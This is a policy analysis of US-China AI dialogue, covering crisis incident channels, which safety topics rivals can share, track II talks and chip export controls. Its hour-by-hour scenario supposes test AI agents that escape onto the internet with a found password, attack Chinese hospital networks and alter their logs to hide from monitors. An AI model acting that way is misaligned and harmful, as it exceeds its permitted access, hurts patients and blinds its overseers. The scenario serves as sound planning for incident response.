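The recipient also has a problem, because the sender could launch an attack and call it an accident. Technical detail can help the recipient tell the two apart. An attacker can easily deny responsibility, but it would ruin its own operation by handing over the addresses and methods that let the victim shut the intruder out.

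### One case, hour by hour

Suppose an American company is testing several hundred AI agents on a copy of a hospital network, to find flaws before criminals do. It is 10 p.m. on Friday in Washington and 11 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. Some of the agents find a password that works outside the test. They reach the internet, look for networks like the one they were practising on, and alter their logs so that the company's monitors show nothing unusual.

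Three hours later, a hospital group in Wuhan loses its patient records. Its engineers trace the intruders to servers rented in the United States and alert the internet regulator. They can't tell whether this was an accident or an American attack.

At hour five, an engineer in California notices that the test is using far too much computing power. The company's lawyers want to know more before anyone tells the government. Without a legal duty to report, the company might wait until Monday. If the law requires a report, the company calls Washington at hour six, when it is 4 a.m. there and 5 p.m. in Beijing.

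With only the existing lines, American officials would struggle to reach Beijing quickly. The defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh, so the earliest call would come at hour 54, late on Monday afternoon in Beijing. The ambassador could try the foreign ministry, as a predecessor did in 2001, but if he had to wait 12 hours, he would not get through until hour 18. Bessent could call He Lifeng, who might have to consult others before replying.

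With an incident channel, the American duty officer sends a signed text about six and a half hours into the incident. It says that a company has lost control of some AI agents, that they are entering medical networks in China, and that nobody yet knows how they got out or how many there are. It lists the addresses the agents are using and promises another message in two hours. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges it by pressing a key, without needing anyone's permission.

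By hour nine, the regulator's staff have confirmed that the list matches the hospitals' records. They block the listed addresses, and the intrusion slows. Officials in Beijing who were preparing to retaliate now have some evidence that the Americans want the intrusion stopped.

At hour 12, the company finds copies of the agents on servers in a third country. A two-way channel does not include that government, so Washington has to contact it separately. The company also discovers that an outsider may have stolen the password and released the agents on purpose. Because the first notice did not give a cause, the second does not need to correct it.

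By hour 18 it is early Sunday in Beijing, and the leadership must decide what to say publicly. It could thank Washington, or it could publish the admission and demand compensation. If Chinese commanders have raised their alert level in the meantime, officers on both sides will need to discuss it, but they cannot hold a call over the defence link for another day and a half. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that if the agents had touched a nuclear command system, the matter should have gone quickly to both leaders.

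If AI agents running on a Chinese open-weight model attacked American power companies, Beijing might know less about the attack than Washington. The first useful message would be a question from Washington, and the honest Chinese answer would be "we do not know". A Chinese official who needs approval for every word might send nothing, and Americans could mistake the silence for guilt. Both governments would have to accept in advance that a prompt "we do not know" is an adequate reply.

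The outlook is worse if the hospitals fail during a standoff over Taiwan. Beijing might refuse to answer as part of its response, as it did in 2022, and each side would suspect that the accident was a cover for something else. Unofficial contacts could help, as they did in 2020 when they told the Pentagon about Chinese fears before Milley made his call. Even without them, the American duty officer should send the addresses, because the engineers in Wuhan can use the list whether or not anyone in Beijing replies.

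## Which AI risks can rivals discuss without strengthening each other's armed forces?

In an emergency, one government need only tell the other what has gone wrong. But to discuss preventing accidents, each side has to explain how its AI systems fail and how it controls them, and armed forces can use some of that knowledge. Rivals can safely compare who tests new models, when, and which results should stop a release. They should withhold the techniques that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, the details of their own defences and any flaws they have not fixed.

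### How safety knowledge can help a rival

Many developers make their models safer with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The model learns to refuse harmful requests, but it also gets better at following instructions, which is useful to armies as well as companies. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, call the spread of such know-how "proliferation". They add that safety research into the inner workings of models seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

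Talks can also reveal how strong or weak a country's AI is. A rival that learns a country defends its networks very well with AI can invest in attacks that do not involve hacking, and one that learns the AI in a power grid is fragile knows what to attack. A government that explained how its companies catch hackers misusing their models would also be telling hackers what to avoid.

Former American officials defend the new dialogue partly because it gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials have the same reason to attend, since they can learn about the United States, so both sides have reason to say little.

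Still, rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons, and neither government wanted the other to have an accidental explosion.

### A test for proposed subjects

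Three questions can sort the subjects:

- Would sharing the information help the rival build better weapons, or better AI for its armed forces?
- Would it expose a weakness, or show what one's own side can detect?
- Would it give the rival access to sensitive systems, where it could steal something or plant a hidden flaw?

The questions condense a list in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper also lists the risk that cooperation speeds up AI everywhere. A "yes" usually limits how much detail the two sides can go into, and seldom rules out a whole subject.

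### How researchers have sorted the subjects

One way to find subjects is to look for what both countries already write about. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and rates the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. It finds strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how they work. The paper uses documents collected in April 2024 and relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump later rescinded, so the American half is out of date.

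Shared concerns suggest what both sides might be willing to discuss, but they do not make the discussion safe. Both governments worry about cyberattacks, for example, but would be very reluctant to share the details. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* therefore set aside topics that seemed too sensitive.

Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, started from the danger instead. They judged four areas of technical work by reasoning from the technology and past cases, and did not run an experiment.

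| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself | Easier |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standards to favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A computing centre for joint research | A partner misuses it or plants a hidden flaw | Harder |
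| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Test methods also make models stronger | Harder |

Verification is easier for rivals to discuss because it can be limited to confirming what one side has declared. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, governments let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A dishonest partner could still build a hidden flaw into a shared verification tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

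Evaluations are harder to discuss safely because testers want to know the worst a model can do, and the techniques that bring this out also improve its ordinary work. Telling early language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into products. A government that wants a dangerous ability can also use a good test of it to measure its own progress.

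Later work is more optimistic about cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by an international group of scientists, notes that Boeing and Airbus share safety information even though they compete. It recommends cooperation on standards for managing risk and on some verification methods and risk evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues partly agree, since they too would accept joint tests for false or biased answers.

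Other proposals would have governments share secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a plan for the United States and China to notify each other of very large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on the abilities of their unreleased models. A rival could use the locations to choose targets, and unreleased models are what a government most wants to hide.

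*The Closing Window* defends the idea by arguing that states need this information to decide when both should stop. That is a good reason to trade secrets, but only deliberately and for something of similar value. Guest and Williams similarly object to accidental disclosure but accept that governments have sometimes calmed a rivalry by revealing what they had. Disclosing locations would give away less, because satellites can already see very large buildings.

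### Testing models before release

Bessent wants the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release. They could discuss much of this without strengthening each other's armed forces. Guest and Williams list risk assessment, outside audits and red teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave) among the lower-risk subjects, as long as nobody shares unpublished technical details. The American order of June 2026 on early access to new models and China's rules on registering models are both public. Officials could compare how long testers need, whether they examine a model with its safeguards switched off, and who can stop a release.

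Rivals should not exchange the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance at hacking or biology, or share its scores before release. The test questions can also be sensitive, because a weapons programme could use a list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen to decide where to concentrate.

American testers can run Chinese open-weight models without permission. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models do. Telling Beijing about this result would help the developer fix the problem and reveal little, provided that the testers withheld the prompts that got the model to help. Chinese testers could examine the best American models only as ordinary customers, unless the companies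 gave them more access. Greater access seems unlikely, since even Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Chinese officials may also be reluctant to compare practices if they think Washington has already decided that its own are best. In May, Bessent said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "then roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

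### Misuse by terrorists

In May, Bessent described the planned talks as a way to keep the most powerful models from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) observes that this framing replaces the rivalry between the two states with a threat they share. Talks about a shared threat are also less likely to strengthen either side's armed forces, because neither side has to discuss its own.

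In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese experts, Chan proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do, so that attackers cannot pick the country with the laxer rules. He also suggests that the two governments share information about people who try to misuse models, and keep a line of communication open in case a terrorist makes an attack look like the work of one of them.

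Rivals can discuss common guidelines without strengthening each other's armed forces, but the guidelines would work better for closed models than for open ones. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to drop its refusals, so the guidelines would also have to cover what developers should check before publishing weights.

Sharing information about attackers is riskier. The recipient could reuse a request that got past a model's safeguards, and a detailed report would show what the sender can detect. The governments may also disagree about who is a terrorist, and one could use the exchange to pursue its critics abroad. Describing the method of attack without including the working request or a list of names would avoid most of these risks.

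Two Chinese contributors support Chan's general idea. Qi Haotian recommends starting with small steps, such as each country adopting its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Zheng Lefeng thinks the subject is easier than military or economic ones because neither country would have to limit its own AI development. But he says two countries are too few, since AI spreads so easily. The American contributor Michael O'Hanlon doubts that such efforts will be enough while the major powers use the same technologies against each other.

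### Loss of control

No state gains if a rival loses control of an AI system far more capable than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that every state has reason to spread methods for controlling such systems, and compares this to sharing permissive action links.

The comparison is imperfect because better methods of control can make military AI more useful, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more effective. A commander who fears that a swarm of drones will ignore an order to return will hesitate to launch it. Guest and Williams would therefore share only methods that add little to a model's usefulness, such as ways to detect unusual behaviour, stop a system from seeking excessive influence, or keep several systems safe when they interact. Even methods for keeping interacting systems safe might help someone build a drone swarm. Descriptions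 of warning signs and past failures are safer to share than training methods.

The two sides may also differ in how much they worry. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and policymakers think AI that rapidly improves itself is a long way off, partly because Chinese companies have less computing power. They worry more about political and social harm, such as fake videos of leaders. But people close to the Chinese negotiators said Beijing wanted the November session to define serious loss of control, so the subject has at least reached the official agenda.

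### Model security and cryptography

Both governments have reason to prevent theft of a powerful closed model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues would limit cooperation to general standards, such as ways for an inspector to confirm, without seeing the weights, that a company protects them. The actual defences must stay secret, because describing them would help thieves.

Model security is awkward to discuss because Washington regards China as among those stealing models. In September, Bessent told a committee of the House of Representatives that Chinese models "distill" from American ones, "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. If American companies explained how they detect distillation, they would help their competitors avoid detection. Each government's spies may also prefer the other's models to be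 badly protected.

Newly found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, are the hardest case. Suppose an American AI model finds a way to break an encryption method that American and Chinese banks both use. Anyone who knows the attack can read other people's secrets until those people switch methods, so sharing it with China would help Chinese intelligence spy and would expose American networks. If the United States keeps the attack secret, Americans are still exposed if Chinese researchers or criminals find it themselves.

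The safest course is to warn everyone to move to a stronger method without explaining the attack. The warning would still tell foreign experts where to look, and it would protect Chinese networks that American spies might want to enter. These drawbacks may be acceptable when banks, hospitals and power companies on both sides depend on the same vulnerable method.

China has reason to want such warnings. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee writes that Beijing fears American companies will develop strong hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. She thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on practices against misuse. In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggests that Washington at least consider letting China use such models for defence. That access would be more likely than a warning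 to strengthen China's armed forces, because a model that finds flaws in one's own networks can also find them in other people's.

### The unofficial dialogues

Experts outside government have been discussing these questions for years. Concordia AI counts twelve unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) focus on the most extreme risks and publish what participants agree on. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Oxford, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, in a passage that *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reproduces. The Beijing statement set out "red lines", which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public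 Good* says include developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators.

Public statements of principle like those from the IDAIS meetings reveal no secrets. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, asked states to prepare for emergencies and support research on independent verification. Under its proposals, developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. The Shanghai meeting dealt with AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

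The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a quieter series of meetings on AI and national security. They have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The Berggruen and Minderoo foundations have paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists the main results as parallel glossaries of AI terms and an agreement to stress human control over nuclear decisions.

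R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, defends the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) on the grounds that outsiders can hold the hundred-hour discussions officials have no time for, and that either government can disown the result. He does not claim that outsiders have better access than diplomats.

### Have they changed official positions?

Official positions have several times followed unofficial ones, but this does not prove that the unofficial ones caused them. For example, the Brookings-Tsinghua group stressed human control over nuclear decisions before Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima in 2024, but American officials had already been urging China to make such a pledge.

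MacCarthy and Schonander write that the talks helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting of May 2024. But Ryan Hass, who takes part in the talks and directs Brookings' China centre, calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

The talks about terrorists are a more recent example. In February 2026 the Tsinghua centre discussed misuse by non-state actors with Brookings in Munich, according to a report the centre published in March. In May Bessent announced his plan for a protocol on the same subject. In between, Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that alarmed governments and banks. That alarm is the simpler explanation for the timing of his plan, although the earlier discussions may have given both sides ideas to work from.

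The closest match is on the Chinese side. In the June collection from Tsinghua, Sun Chenghao called for ways of classifying and grading AI risks that a broad range of countries could accept. Beijing's reported aims for the November session included a shared way of grading risks and a voice for other countries. Sun may have influenced the officials, or he may have been describing a position they already held.

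Even Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends the organisation behind IDAIS, says in *Theories of change for track II diplomacy* that public arguments for unofficial talks are "often extremely fuzzy". Better evidence of their influence would be an official's account of where an idea came from, or a phrase that appeared in an unofficial text before any government used it. Historians had to wait decades for such evidence about the Pugwash scientists.

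### How independent are the Chinese participants?

The Tsinghua researchers stay close to their government's public position. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said the two countries should help AI "better contribute to the progress of human civilization" and benefit all countries, in Fudan University's translation. The introduction to the Tsinghua collection in June calls for AI to "better serve the progress of human civilization and the shared well-being". Xiao Qian, writing there, asks Washington to change its mindset and says China has repeatedly been open to dialogue. Neither she nor Sun criticises Chinese policy.

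They do say things that a spokesman probably would not. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants both countries to consider AI's benefits there. Zheng, in the Brookings collection, calls the Lima promise "largely symbolic". The Chinese scientists in IDAIS have gone further by signing a warning that AI may threaten humanity's existence within our lifetimes. Chan reports that Chinese leaders do not talk in those terms. Beijing evidently tolerates such statements but may not agree with them.

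The number of dialogues can also overstate their variety. According to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the centre held four more rounds with European experts in 2024 and 2025, so Americans and Europeans may be hearing the same few Chinese experts.

The American participants Hass and Edelman have also worked in government, which helps them judge what officials could use, but they are free to criticise Washington in public. The Chinese participants' closeness to their government has some value too, because those who know the official limits can tell visitors which ideas would fail. But when a Chinese participant accepts an idea that goes beyond published policy, visitors cannot easily tell whether Beijing is testing a new position or the expert is speaking only for himself.

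## Is regular dialogue with China worth its costs?

Talks can do harm even if they give away no military secrets, because a government may postpone other measures to keep its rival talking. The AI dialogue itself has done the United States little harm so far. Most of the harm that critics can document comes from Trump's wider effort to stay on good terms with Xi, which helped delay tougher chip controls for part of 2026. On present evidence, the dialogue is worth keeping as long as American officials continue to keep chip controls separate from it.

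### The case for talking

Supporters of dialogue point to dangers that both countries face. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and show how two nations can "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". According to The Straits Times, he also warned against illusions about the differences between them. His support carries some weight because he was also pushing for tighter chip controls, so he did not favour talks unconditionally.

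He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. Its new president, Sarah Beran, told the same audience that in 23 years as a diplomat she had never stopped believing in communication as a way to manage differences. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a Xinhua report, also quotes the committee's executive vice chair, Evan Greenberg, who said that rivalry alone should not come to define the relationship. Neither speaker gave an example of talks that had prevented harm, and an organisation of this kind would be expected to favour dialogue.

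Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong one. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Each government could do much of that work alone, but an American planner can only guess how a Chinese commander would read a malfunctioning drone. A joint exercise would let the planner compare that guess with a Chinese answer.

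Contacts also have to exist before a crisis. Without a working incident channel, the two sides have relied mostly on direct contacts between senior officials, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China*. Those officials are Bessent and He Lifeng, and if either left office, that contact would be lost. Regular meetings would also let the junior staff who would have to handle a warning at night get to know each other.

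Another argument for dialogue is that it could make rules at home easier to adopt. Suppose the United States made its companies wait thirty days before releasing each new model, so that officials could test it. If the companies had a three-month lead and Chinese developers did not wait, the rule would shorten that lead by a third. If China imposed the same wait, the lead would not change, and opponents of the rule would lose one of their best arguments. Trump has moved in this direction since September. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that "we're going to work together on reasonable regulations", as Frudd reports.

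The argument depends on Americans believing that the Chinese rule is real and similar to their own. That is some way off, because China's assessments of new models deal mainly with content and the American order of June 2026 is voluntary.

Chinese officials defend dialogue in general terms. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called it "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all" in Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, told the November dinner that both countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation", and that China's "great rejuvenation" and making America great again could complement each other. These remarks show that Beijing wants to be seen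 talking. The aims that people close to the negotiators described for November, such as rules for reporting incidents, are better evidence that it wants something from the talks.

### Objections and replies

The National Institute for Public Policy warned that Beijing would use talks to slow its competitors, but this can happen only if the Americans stop something while they talk. None of the published understandings on AI requires an American company or agency to stop anything, so they cannot yet have given China time. A delay in enforcing chip controls could have given China time, and the events of November 2026 are the best test of whether it did.

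A related fear is that Washington will start making concessions to get meetings. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, judged the Beijing meeting of May 2026 a successful "maintenance check" that had not compromised American security. But Trump afterwards called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip", and Harding warned that Beijing might seek delays in those sales in return for meetings with American officials. He thought such a bargain would be "a grave strategic miscalculation".

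By mid-September, a week before Xi came to Washington, the administration had still not announced a proposed $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan that Congress had approved in advance, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). That looks like the delay Harding feared, though the reason is unclear. In May the acting navy secretary said the United States was pausing sales to keep enough munitions for its operation against Iran, but Hegseth then denied any link between the arms sales and the operation.

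Supporters of dialogue can reply that a meeting is worth concessions only when it is a favour. If technical staff met on fixed dates, whatever else was happening, neither government could easily demand concessions for attending. Beijing could still cancel, as it did in 2022 and 2024, but Washington would have no reason to offer concessions in advance to secure the next session.

Harding also foresaw a cost in the phrase "constructive strategic stability". He thought Beijing might justify retaliation for an arms sale by calling the sale a breach of that consensus. In November a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry made a similar argument about chips, saying that new American controls deviated from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The vague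 joint phrase gave Beijing something to cite, but it did not stop Washington from issuing the controls.

China's government has standing whether or not Americans meet it, because the country has the world's second-strongest AI industry. Some critics still dislike summits for adding to that standing, and Xi does benefit from them. He faces a party congress in 2027 at which most observers expect him to win a fourth term, and steady relations with Washington help him while he purges senior officials. Trump benefits from the ceremony too. In Shenzhen, Xi met him at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

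A government can also hold talks so that it has something to point to when voters ask what it is doing about AI. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) noted that the AI talks had produced few tangible results. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd has said that Beijing wants these meetings to be "minimalist, completely scripted and producing zero outcomes". If he is right, Beijing values the meetings more than any result. That is a good reason to expect little from the talks, but it doesn't show that they have displaced action. To show that, critics would need to find a measure that an agency had ready and shelved for the sake of the dialogue, and chip controls are the only known candidate.

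The complaint that China sends people without technical authority was fair in Geneva, and He Lifeng's seniority only partly resolves it. The obvious remedy is to include agencies that test models in the working sessions. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about Washington, where in 2026 one department repeatedly failed to carry out what the president had approved. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was "having some patience for the US as it tries to decide" (*China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times).

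### Why some Chinese commentators distrust the offer

Chinese sceptics suspect the Americans of playing for time. In July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference. A Global Times commentary said that Washington no longer expected to knock China out in one blow and was trying to keep its "window of advantage" for as long as possible.

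Asia Times (2026) reports that Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" from the September talks. He thought Washington wanted AI rules that would lock other countries into a lasting disadvantage, and that it would not compromise on access to technology, the issue China cares about most. He also called Trump's approach a manoeuvre before the midterm elections and expected containment to become more obvious after the vote.

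The next tightening of chip controls came thirteen days after the election, so Chen can claim he was right. American journalists attribute it to other causes, chiefly a spy scandal and a quarrel inside the cabinet, but a Chinese official who had read Chen in the summer would find his explanation simpler. This suspicion makes a dialogue harder to use, because even a sincere American proposal for testing models may look like an attempt to slow the development of Chinese ones.

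### Do summits weaken chip controls?

At least one summit with China led the US to suspend an export control. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it, so that a banned firm could not buy through a subsidiary. Six weeks later the department suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year. The Trump administration had promised to do so in the trade deal that followed the Busan summit, as International Trade Insights (2025) explains. China made a valuable concession in exchange, suspending new controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

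Critics make a similar claim about the long delay before Shenzhen. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide sales of AI chips and promised a replacement, but none came for eighteen months. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips for use in China, but they could rent time on them in places such as Malaysia. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

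| Date in 2026 | Chip controls | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump approves action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips; Commerce resists | Beijing summit, 13–15 May |
| Late May | Commerce issues guidance on licences for Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries | China objects on 4 June |
| August | Trump approves action again; Commerce resists | Preparations for Xi's visit |
| 5 November | Trump approves action a third time | Two weeks before Shenzhen |
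| 16 November | Commerce releases a rule on overseas data centres | Trump leaves for Asia |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 24 November | | China extends a pause on its own minerals controls |

The information about the approvals comes from Caputo and Curi (2026), *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, an Axios report based on six high-level sources. According to the report, Bessent pressed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at a meeting on 5 November to act against companies suspected of sending chips to China. Lutnick warned Trump that this "will start a trade war with China". Trump decided against him, and Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back". The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

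The best evidence that diplomacy caused the delay comes from Trump. Asked about Lutnick, he said that without it "you could have a blow-up with China", according to Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026). The Los Angeles Times also blames the delay on Trump's courtship of Xi and on advisers who disliked commercial warfare.

But the delay began in May 2025, five months before Trump and Xi first met in his second term, so the summits cannot explain all of it. Nvidia had lobbied hard for sales to China, arguing that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Trump and Lutnick largely accepted that argument, and in January 2026 the department began to consider licences for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming they would be refused. Summits also did not reliably lead to leniency.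 The guidance on subsidiaries came about two weeks after the Beijing meeting, and Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions just before he meets Xi.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has been under American investigation for possible chip smuggling.

#### What the rule does

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip power in American export rules. An Nvidia H200 chip rates roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer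 cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among them. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have ninety days to obtain a licence.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent. If that forecast is roughly right, the months of delay mattered. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the rule the first good-faith effort to close such loopholes "in a year and a half".

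GZERO Media, however, thinks the administration designed the rule to avoid antagonising Beijing too much. The rule exempts computing power used only for the recommendation systems of shops and social media, and officials will judge licence applications case by case. By 20 November the department had apparently not put Megaspeed on its blacklist, which Bessent had wanted.

#### How China responded

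On 17 November China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi still met Trump two days later. China could also have retaliated by letting its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November, but it extended the suspension on 24 November.

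Beijing had its own reasons to be patient. Trump had publicly lobbied Nvidia to take Huang back, and the company did. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believes in selling technology there. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the trade truce separate from the AI dispute but "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

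The two governments can still bargain over the rule. The trade truce, including the minerals suspension, expires on 10 January 2027. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, and the ninety-day period for existing data centres ends in mid-February. The Miami summit falls before all three dates. If the department loosened the rule soon after Miami without giving a technical reason, the claim that summits weaken controls would look much stronger.

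So far, the case supports only the claim that Trump's wish for good relations slowed the controls. It did not prevent them, and nobody has reported that he delayed them to protect the AI dialogue. Bessent, who leads that dialogue, pushed the rule through. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reads this as a signal that work with Beijing on AI risks "won't come at the expense" of such measures.

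#### Chips as something to trade

American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation, but Remler expects the Chinese to raise them anyway, because they are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. Trading chips directly for safety promises would be a bad deal for Washington, because it could not take back chips once a Chinese company had installed them, while Beijing could break a promise about testing at any time. Delivering the chips in smaller batches, each sent only if China had kept its last promise, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

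The chips that Washington is willing to sell may not win many concessions from Beijing either. In May Nvidia was still seeking the Chinese government's approval to sell the H200 in China. Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, although he thought it was "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reports. Refusing to trade chips means Washington gives up little for the dialogue, but it also limits what the dialogue can achieve, because Beijing has little reason to promise major concessions in return for talks alone.

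### "China will not slow down"

American officials often cite China as the reason not to slow AI development. Trump treats AI as a race with a single winner and says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His first claim is too broad, since agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. His second is more plausible, because defenders with a stronger model can find flaws in their network before attackers with a weaker one do.

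Commentators in China cite American chip controls as proof that the country must build its own chips and models, and say that further curbs will only speed this up. If an American proposed that both sides slow down, a Chinese official could answer that Washington was already slowing China by force.

Chinese officials also say that their country is not in the race Americans describe. According to the Los Angeles Times, China claims that it wants specialised AI systems for its industries, and that the real threat is American companies pursuing an all-powerful AI with little federal oversight. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that China's advantage was "never about building the largest model" but lay in its many factories and uses for AI.

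Chinese companies, at least, are competing near the frontier. Firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have released models that match leading American ones on important tests, so Beijing could have something to lose by accepting a limit on the most powerful systems. Washington could find out what Beijing would accept by proposing a limit that both sides could check. It would have to be ready to accept the limit itself, but Trump has ruled out rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology".

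The claim that China will not slow down is a reason for the United States not to slow down alone, but it is a poor reason for refusing to ask whether China would do the same. If the United States never tests the claim, it will keep racing even if the claim is wrong. A Chinese promise of restraint would not be enough, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. The two sides would need talks to work out what they could check.

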